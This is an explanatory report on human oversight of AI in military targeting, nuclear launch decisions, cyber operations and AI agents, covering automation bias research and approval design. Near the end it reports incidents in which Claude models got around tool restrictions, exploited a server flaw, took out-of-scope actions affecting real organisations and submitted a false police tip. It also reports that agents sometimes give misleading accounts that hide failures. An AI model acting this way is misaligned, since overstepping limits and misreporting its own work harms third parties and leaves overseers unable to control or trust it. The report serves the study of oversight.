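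Preventing this requires numerical limits, and the December draft from Geneva named the kinds of limit without giving numbers. States could set a maximum area, duration and number of strikes for each approval, and require a senior officer to approve anything larger. They could ban automatic renewal and require someone to check recent images of the area before each new mission. They could also cap how many missions one officer may have running at once. Without that cap, an officer could approve hundreds of small missions without studying any of them.

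Limits this tight would permit much of what armed forces already do. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with someone watching who can intervene. The same limits would rule out sending a swarm to hunt vehicles in a town for an afternoon. They would therefore restrict newer uses most, as armies seek to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

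## What makes human review more reliable, and how can its reliability be measured?

Limits set before a mission don't help an officer reviewing a list of buildings that software has proposed as targets. The officer usually has time to check them properly, so the number of mistakes that get through depends largely on how the army organises the review. Researchers have tested several ways to improve reviews like this, but mostly on doctors and people recruited online, not on soldiers.

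The online experiments may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers on an Amazon crowdsourcing site, who had no stake in the task and a financial reason to hurry. When experts did tasks that resembled their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Targeting officers are experts doing their own work, but the 20-second checks reported in Gaza suggest that an army can also give experts a reason to hurry.

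### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this method and two similar ones on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements. In some versions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

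When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice right away followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three delaying methods, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so delaying the advice recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. The three methods worked about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for making people stop and think than for having them judge first in particular.

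Doctors' decisions in emergencies give some further support. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide against a countdown whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, and the AI's recommendation appeared partway through. In the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, only two people switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. This slightly overstates how well participants resisted wrong recommendations, because in 31 of those decisions they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

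The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about violence. The interventions were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, a group that Buçinca and colleagues also found benefited less.

Hiding the software's output from reviewers is harder in targeting than it was in the experiments. If officers see only sites that the software has proposed, they know itVflagged a site as soon as they receive the file. To prevent this, the unit would have to mix in sites that the software did not propose. Officers could then write down what each building is and who uses it before they see the software's label. Adding one extra site for every real proposal would double the work.

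### Showing doubts and reasons

Adding a confidence score, which could direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases, made no significant difference when Buçinca and colleagues tried it. A score also can't help with a mistake the software is confident about, such as one caused by an outdated file that describes a clinic as a command post.

Comparing several models may work better. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three unrelated AI models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence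 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Because the traffic light depends on other models' ratings, it would stay green if they had all learned the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Explanations have a worse record. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking its content. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easy-to-read explanation.

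Explanations can still help if they are easy to check. Across five experiments with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. In targeting, an officer can see at once whether an outline drawn around a supposed launch rail contains one, but can't easily check a statement that someone's movements "match a militant profile."

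The wording of an AI's advice also affects how well people review it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. A biased AI's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as those made without AI. Targeting software could report "tracked vehicle, no weapon visible" instead of "valid target", but officers may then pay less attention to good advice as well as bad.

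A simpler change is to make rejecting a target as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, officers will probably approve more targets that the AI chose by mistake.

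None of these experiments tested a display that shows evidence that a target may be mislabeled next to its label. At Minab, staff reportedly skipped notices that their intelligence was old. It would have been harder to skip a satellite photograph of brightly painted school walls next to the words "naval base".

### Training on known failures

Practice with specific failures, such as a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier, is more likely to improve officers' ability to tell sound targets from wrong ones (d′ in signal detection terms) than a general warning that software makes mistakes. A general warning may make officers more suspicious of every target, which lowers the threshold c without improving d′, so they veto more sound targets along with the wrong ones. According to the EDPS, research has found that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias.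 The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little such practice.

Training alone does not make human review reliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than those of the doctors who received error-free recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Some of the gap may also have arisen because the first group lacked correct advice in three cases, even if they didn't follow the errors.

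Training people to notice their own biases has had mixed results too. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes. It also describes a study in which similar training did not reduce medical students' mistakes.

An army that trains officers on real failures must first find them, and must search again whenever engineers update the software. The officers still will not have practised on failures that the search missed.

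### Evidence the machine did not use

Hiding the software's answer does not make a reviewer's judgement fully independent, because the same confusing evidence can mislead both. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs of this in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In cases where one person disagreed with an AI that was wrong, another person who had not seen the AI's advice would have been right only 47% of the time. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, also points out that further human review can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

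A new source of evidence, such as a recent drone flight or a phone call to someone nearby, can reveal a mistake that nobody could see in the old evidence. The officer has to find out where the information came from, since two reports copied from a single old database entry count as one source.

The evidence for requiring a second source comes more from cases like Minab than from experiments, but the reasoning is strong. However, a drone that is checking a warehouse can't watch a road for ambushes, and some targets have no second source. An army could require one for every planned strike on a building, since there is usually time to wait, but it would have to accept sometimes not attacking a real command post.

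### A second reviewer

The EDPS calls review by two people the "four-eyes principle" and distinguishes two versions. One reviewer can check the other's decision, or both can judge the case without seeing each other's answers.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the software's mistakes, and either of them can veto a strike. If their misses are independent, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. But if one reviewer misses a mistake, the other is usually more likely to miss it too. If each has a miss rate of m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

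Share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a mistake is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. The second reviewer still helps, but more than twice as many mistakes get through as simple multiplication suggests. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches no mistakes that the first one missed.

Shared data and a shared screen can easily produce a correlation that high. Imagine that two reviewers check 100 mistakes, 18 of which come from an outdated file and look correct to anyone who relies on it. Both reviewers rely on the file, and each independently misses 15% of the other 82 mistakes. Each then misses about 30, and about 20 of these are the same mistakes, including all 18 from the file. A third reviewer with the same file would catch most of the other 2 but none of the 18. A recent photograph might reveal many of the 18,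 so buying one would help the army more than hiring a third reviewer.

The result also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. In the table, each reviewer catches 70% of wrong targets and vetoes 10% of sound ones.

| Rule | Wrong targets stopped, if independent | Wrong targets stopped, if correlation is 0.5 | Sound targets vetoed, if independent | Sound targets vetoed, if correlation is 0.5 |
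|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two can veto | 91% | 80.5% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both must object | 49% | 59.5% | 1% | 5.5% |

Requiring two reviewers to object before a strike is cancelled is worse for stopping wrongful strikes than having one reviewer. Yet Berger and colleagues recommend an arrangement that has this effect, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If the AI proposes a wrong target, the strike is cancelled only if both people object.

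Across the ten datasets, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving a person the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and people who initially disagreed with correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time. It could suit a hospital that cares equally about both kinds of error. An army that wants people to act as a safeguard should let either reviewer stop the strike, and accept more false vetoes.

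Reviewers should also not see each other's answers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from a colleague. People may be reluctant to overrule a colleague, so reviewers could find it harder to reject a target file that an officer has already approved than one with only the software's label.

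### Workload and the freedom to refuse

Most of these remedies take time, so a unit that adds them without adding staff may only make officers rush through more files. Fewer files per person should reduce haste, but won't stop attention from fading when mistakes are rare. Shorter shifts may do more than longer reviews to keep officers attentive.

Even a reviewer with enough time may be afraid to overrule the system. The EDPS cites Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent automated debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded them for the number of notices.

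In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, describe six dimensions of human control over military AI. These are freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. They also want a culture in which people report mistakes and losses of control.

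An army could make officers freer to veto strikes by forbidding commanders to set approval targets or to mark officers down for an honest veto that proves wrong. It could also require a commander who overrules a veto to sign for the strike personally. There is little direct evidence about how much such rules increase the share of bad targets that officers catch. The rules would probably also lead officers to reject more sound targets, so the army would still need to identify those who do so too often and retrain them without punishing them.

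Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised that 1% to 7% and made people more likely to override the AI, which improved their accuracy. An "unverified" button that sends the target back for more intelligence might help, but only if officers know that their superiors want them to use it.

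### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has written some of these remedies into law. The European Commission's online *Article 14* gives the Act's rule on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of "automation bias". But the trained doctors in Pakistan presumably knew AI could be wrong, and its mistakes still lowered their scores.

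The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If the EU or member states consider this requirement disproportionate, they can drop it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

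Having the two people check separately should make their mistakes less correlated, but the Act doesn't require them to use different evidence. Both could compare the same blurred photograph with the same database entry. The Act also sets no minimum catch rate, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective". The rules for this group of high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

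The Act does not cover targeting software made for armies, because it excludes AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. One reason, according to the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military uses. An army could still adopt the two-person rule voluntarily.

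### Testing reviewers with planted mistakes

An army can measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss only if it knows which targets are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant some wrong ones. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. At unpredictable times, the software adds a picture of a weapon or other threat to an X-ray image of luggage. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught it, so the test also trains them and helps keep them alert.

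For targeting, tests of human review should take place in a realistic exercise, with the usual software, workload and commanders, because a mistake planted in a live queue could lead to a real strike if someone approved it and the safeguard failed. Testers would mix false targets with valid ones and count how many of each the reviewers rejected.

In the mammography experiment reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

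Mistakes planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch every bus labelled as a troop carrier may still approve a strike on a school that an old file lists as a naval base. The mistakes should also be about as rare as they are in war. If 12 of every 40 targets are false, reviewers will probably become more suspicious than usual, and the test will overstate their catch rate.

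Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss a share m of mistakes, the chance that they catch all of n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on their miss rate is the value of m for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

Reviewers who catch all of 30 planted mistakes could therefore still be missing about 10% of mistakes overall. To show that they miss less than 1%, they have to catch all of about 300, and no finite test can show that they miss none. If they miss one of the 300, the upper bound on their miss rate rises to about 1.6%.

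A test that large takes planning. If one target in 100 is a planted mistake, a unit that reviews 1,000 targets a day needs 30 days to see 300 planted mistakes. The mistakes must also differ, because repeating the same one 300 times would mostly measure whether reviewers recognize that mistake. The result applies only to the kinds of mistake in the test, and a software update can make the result out of date.

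A much smaller test can expose a bad process. Reviewers who miss 30% of mistakes have less than one chance in 1,000 of catching all 20 mistakes in a 20-mistake test. An army could therefore run a small test every month to look for serious problems, and a large one before it claims that its reviewers are highly reliable.

### Approval rates and review times

Software can automatically record how often an army's reviewers approve decisions and how long they take, but neither figure shows whether they catch mistakes. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). That could mean that they deferred to it too readily, or that it was usually right.

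Two reviewers can have the same approval rate but catch very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 50 and approves the other 95%. A reviewer who rejects 50 targets at random also approves 95%, but on average catches only two or three of the mistakes.

Review time has a similar weakness. An officer can spend ten minutes rereading an outdated file, or leave it open without reading it. Another might need only 20 seconds to see that a supposed rocket launcher is a crane. Officers who know that their superiors are measuring time can also keep each file open for as long as the rule requires, which is one of the problems with a five-second minimum.

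Extreme figures can still show that review isn't working, even without a controlled test, as when officers approve thousands of targets within seconds and never open the evidence. An investigator would learn more from records of which evidence the officers opened, and of how often the software's answer changed their first judgement, than from time alone. An approval rate also becomes more informative once the army knows the software's error rate. If 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and the officers reject only 20, they have caught at most 20% of the mistakes, however long they spent.

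## Does the requirement work for nuclear launch and other irreversible actions?

Requiring a human to make every nuclear launch decision is practical because these decisions are so rare. No government has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, while a targeting unit may review 1,000 proposals a day. The requirement doesn't need a large staff of reviewers, and the effort is small compared with the harm of a mistake, which could kill millions of people. AI agents that work on real computer systems are harder to oversee because they can take thousands of actions a day, and somebody has to identify the few that may do permanent damage.

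### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two countries had not made this statement before, as Biden's national security adviser noted in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

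Biden's domestic policy was broader. Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that it required a human "in the loop" both for informing and for executing decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would include the warnings and advice that reach a president before any decision.

Congress declared in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, according to Prokerala's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). Two supporters of the section, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, wrote to Donald Trump in September 2026 asking him to get Xi Jinping to commit to keeping humans in control of launch decisions.

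In June 2026, a Senate committee had already proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the next defence act, which would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so even senators who want more autonomy elsewhere accept an absolute ban for this decision. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), and the ban will become law only if the final text includes it.

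Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Russia joined neither that pledge nor the statement by Biden and Xi, though its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president.

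Yet these governments did not support a United Nations resolution on the same subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

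The votes don't show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers AI throughout the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, a much wider subject than the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the two countries also opposed a general resolution on military AI that autumn, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5. They may have objected more to the UN setting rules for military AI than to the principle of human control.

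### From warning to launch

The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, but might have only minutes to decide. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If the president wants to launch American land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them, the time available is:

Time to decide = flight time − detection and assessment − reaching and briefing the president − sending the order and launching

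The real figures are secret and would vary, but if detection and assessment take 5 minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes another 5, and the last step takes 8, the president has 12 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight in which to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes or less, which on these assumptions leaves no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

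Software that cut assessment from 5 minutes to 2 would give the president 15 minutes instead of 12, but it would take those 3 minutes from the officers best placed to recognise a false alarm.

The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the attack lands. Submarines at sea would probably survive it, so a country that has them can wait until it knows whether the warning was real. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Its prime minister writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders to open if an attack destroys the government, so a human makes that decision in advance, without a deadline. The United States could also choose to wait, at the risk of losing many of its land-based missiles.

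### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

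He wasn't certain. He later told the journalist David Hoffman that he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and that he knew the satellite system was new and had flaws. Soviet radar had not confirmed the launches either, although it could not yet have detected missiles that far away. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

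Petrov had an engineer's knowledge of the system, evidence from outside it, and the confidence to contradict the computer. He believed other officers on the rota, who had more conventional military training, might have reported an attack. His superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in the logbook.

Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He could not launch anything, and the officers and political leaders above him might also have doubted a five-missile attack. His case is famous because it ended well, so it is as poor a guide to how often human review works as the failure at Minab.

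American officers have caught false alarms too. In November 1979 their warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of missiles. Both times, staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. Planting mistakes to test nuclear reviewers could cause a false alarm like the one in 1979.

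### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is the system most often cited as a machine that could start a nuclear attack by itself. Most of what the public knows about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, through Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and the work of the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair. By these accounts, the Soviet Union put Perimeter on duty in 1985 to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. It worked roughly like this:

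1. In a crisis, the leaders activated the system.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking of the ground and radiation.
3. If the system detected explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decided to retaliate, they fired special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

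Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but Russia has not published how it works now. Public evidence therefore does not establish that it can launch without people or that it uses AI.

If the accounts are right, Perimeter kept human officers in the loop. But the machine determined when they got their authority, and they would have had little information except its report that bombs had fallen and Moscow was not responding. Some of its defenders say it still made accidental war less likely, because leaders who could rely on it to retaliate later had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

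### Human decisions based on a machine's picture

If an AI had been doing Petrov's job and had passed the warning on as genuine, the Soviet leader would still have decided whether to launch. Neither the statement by Biden and Xi nor the Senate committee's ban would have required a person in Petrov's place, because both concern only the final decision. Biden's wording and the pledge with Britain and France come closer to requiring one, since they also cover what informs that decision.

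General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Under that rule, AI could still combine data from satellites and radars, estimate how likely an attack is, predict the enemy's next move and rank possible responses. If it offered a president three strike plans and left out the option to wait, it would have narrowed the president's choices even though the president made the final decision.

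Suppose a satellite system detects every real nuclear attack and raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. An alarm is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. Now add a radar that also detects every real attack but wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000. An alarm from both systems has about a 91% chance of being real, but launching in response would still carry about a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which is an enormous risk.

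The radar helps this much only if its errors are independent of the satellites'. If one AI model interprets both, a single flaw could make both appear to show an attack. The president would then see two confirmations based on one mistake, and automation bias would make that harder to notice.

Better AI could also prevent false alarms, for example by recognising sunlight on clouds. It is probably safest to use AI to flag possible false alarms, while requiring people to confirm any attack from the original sensor data. Those people should judge the data before they see the software's conclusion, and at least one of them should be able to tell the president directly that they disagree. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that the principle of human launch authority has to be turned into operational safeguards.

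The Senate committee's draft doesn't go that far. It also leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association. An officer could therefore comply with the draft while giving the president a list of cities and bases that AI had selected.

### Cyber operations

A person can approve a cyberattack without knowing which computers it will reach. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting package. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. If a commander approved the release, that approval covered the operation as a whole but almost none of the individual victims.

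As with a loitering munition, the attacker can set limits beforehand. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, attacked only industrial equipment with a particular configuration and was set to stop spreading after a certain date. It still infected many thousands of other computers, but did little damage to them. A human reviewer could examine limits like these before release, when there is usually plenty of time.

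Cyber defence often can't wait for human approval, because an intruder may take over a network within minutes. Most defensive actions are easy to undo. If software wrongly disconnects an accountant's laptop, a technician can reconnect it. But disconnecting the monitors in an intensive-care unit could cause irreversible harm, so the software needs some way to distinguish the two cases before it acts.

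### Which actions need approval?

AI agents pose the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that manages a company's files, email and payments can't ask a person to approve every action. A written list, a separate program or the agent's own judgement could determine which actions need approval. A person can review only the actions flagged this way, so any irreversible action that isn't flagged goes ahead without review.

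Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible. A flag catches 97 of the 100 and wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The reviewer gets 592 requests, only 16% of which concern irreversible actions, and the three irreversible actions the flag missed go ahead without review.

Making the flag more sensitive increases the number of false requests. The table uses the signal detection model from earlier and assumes that the flag doesn't get better at telling the two kinds of action apart.

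| Irreversible actions flagged, out of 100 | Other actions flagged, out of 9,900 | Total requests | Share that matter | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 495 | 592 | 16% | 10 hours |
| 99 | about 1,140 | about 1,240 | 8% | 21 hours |
| 99.9 on average | about 3,280 | about 3,380 | 3% | 56 hours |

Reviewers also miss mistakes among the requests they do see:

Overall catch rate = share of mistakes flagged × share of flagged mistakes that the reviewer stops

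If the flag finds 97% of the mistakes and the reviewer stops 80% of those, together they stop about 78% of all mistakes. That share could be much lower if the agent does its own flagging. An agent that wrongly believes a folder contains only temporary files will delete it without asking, because that belief makes the deletion look safe.

### What agents did on real websites

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a case in which a list of forbidden actions had a gap. One of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to buy things, open or log in to accounts, give out personal details or send anything that could do damage. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18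 July the model came across a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip.

The website's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. If detectives had acted on the tip, a review that late could not have recovered their time or undone the distress of the victim's family.

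The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

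Better lists would not have prevented all of this. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. A flag triggered by certain commands or addresses may fail if the agent reaches the same result another way.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents occurred or what share of runs contained them. The company's new monitoring tool reportedly blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but known cases are easier to block than new kinds. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that the monitoring is reliable.

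In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same rate should not be expected in ordinary use, because the test called for hacking, the internet connection was on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

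A safer rule would list what an agent may do without asking and require approval for everything else. An agent with permission only to read pages would have had to ask before sending the tip, but it would also have to ask before many harmless actions. The company would have to enforce the list outside the agent, for example by blocking outgoing forms at the network, so that the agent could not get around it just by persisting.

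### Why people stop reading the requests

People who oversee AI agents usually also want the agents to finish a task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on what happens when these users must approve one step after another. Many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In one study that the review cites, even experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. But agents sometimes give misleading reports of their own behaviour, including ones that hide failures. A request for approval should therefore show the actual command and the files or people it will affect, not only the agent's description of it.

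Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at the job. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for handling its failures. A programmer who has not written code for a year may not notice a dangerous line in an agent's work. To counter this, they recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotation of reviewers, and work that keeps reviewers' skills in use.

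Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports or studies of older kinds of automation. It doesn't establish how often people approve a harmful action. But the example's numbers make fatigue easy to understand. If 10 of the 100 irreversible actions are mistakes, only 10 of the 592 requests deserve a refusal, and someone who approved all of them unread would be right more than 98% of the time.

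### Making actions reversible

It is often better to change the action so that it no longer needs approval. A company can delay the action, carry it out in stages or keep a backup.

| Method | Example | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold an email for ten minutes; keep deleted files for 30 days | Harm that nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Backup | Restore a database from yesterday's copy | A leak of private data, or harm while the system is down |
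| Staged execution | Change 1% of the records, check them, then continue | Harm in the first stage, or harm that takes longer to appear |

Delaying the moment when an action becomes irreversible helps only if somebody or something finds the mistake in time. A delay works well for a deleted folder, because its owner will probably look for it within 30 days, but less well for a payment to the wrong supplier if nobody checks the accounts until the end of the quarter.

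Backups have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. The NotPetya malware destroyed nearly all of Maersk's copies of the data that controlled access to its network, because the copies were connected to one another. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computer holding it offline before the attack. An agent with permission to delete both a database and its backup can do the same damage.

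Carrying out an action in stages limits harm that nobody predicted. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. If it had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000. Technicians could repair the computers, but airlines had already cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals had postponed operations. An action whose effects on computers can be reversed may still do permanent harm to people who depend on them.

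Making actions reversible reduces the reviewer's work only if the company also stops flagging them. Suppose 80 of the 100 irreversible actions are deletions, and 400 of the 495 false requests also concern deletions. Once secure backups protect all the files, the company can let agents delete them without asking. Requests then fall from 592 to about 114, and the expected number of irreversible actions that nobody reviews falls from 3 to 0.6.

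The remaining 20 irreversible actions might include publishing a customer's records, sending money abroad or changing the dose on a hospital pump. Restoring a backup would not undo these, so they still need approval. But with only 114 requests, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, and three people could finish in a working day.

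## Would states keep to the requirement, and could anyone check?

A company can enforce an approval rule on its own network by blocking anything an AI agent sends without approval. Nobody can block an army's weapons that way, so in war the requirement would depend on states choosing to keep it. They may not keep it if they expect to lose to an enemy that ignores it.

### The fear of keeping the rule alone

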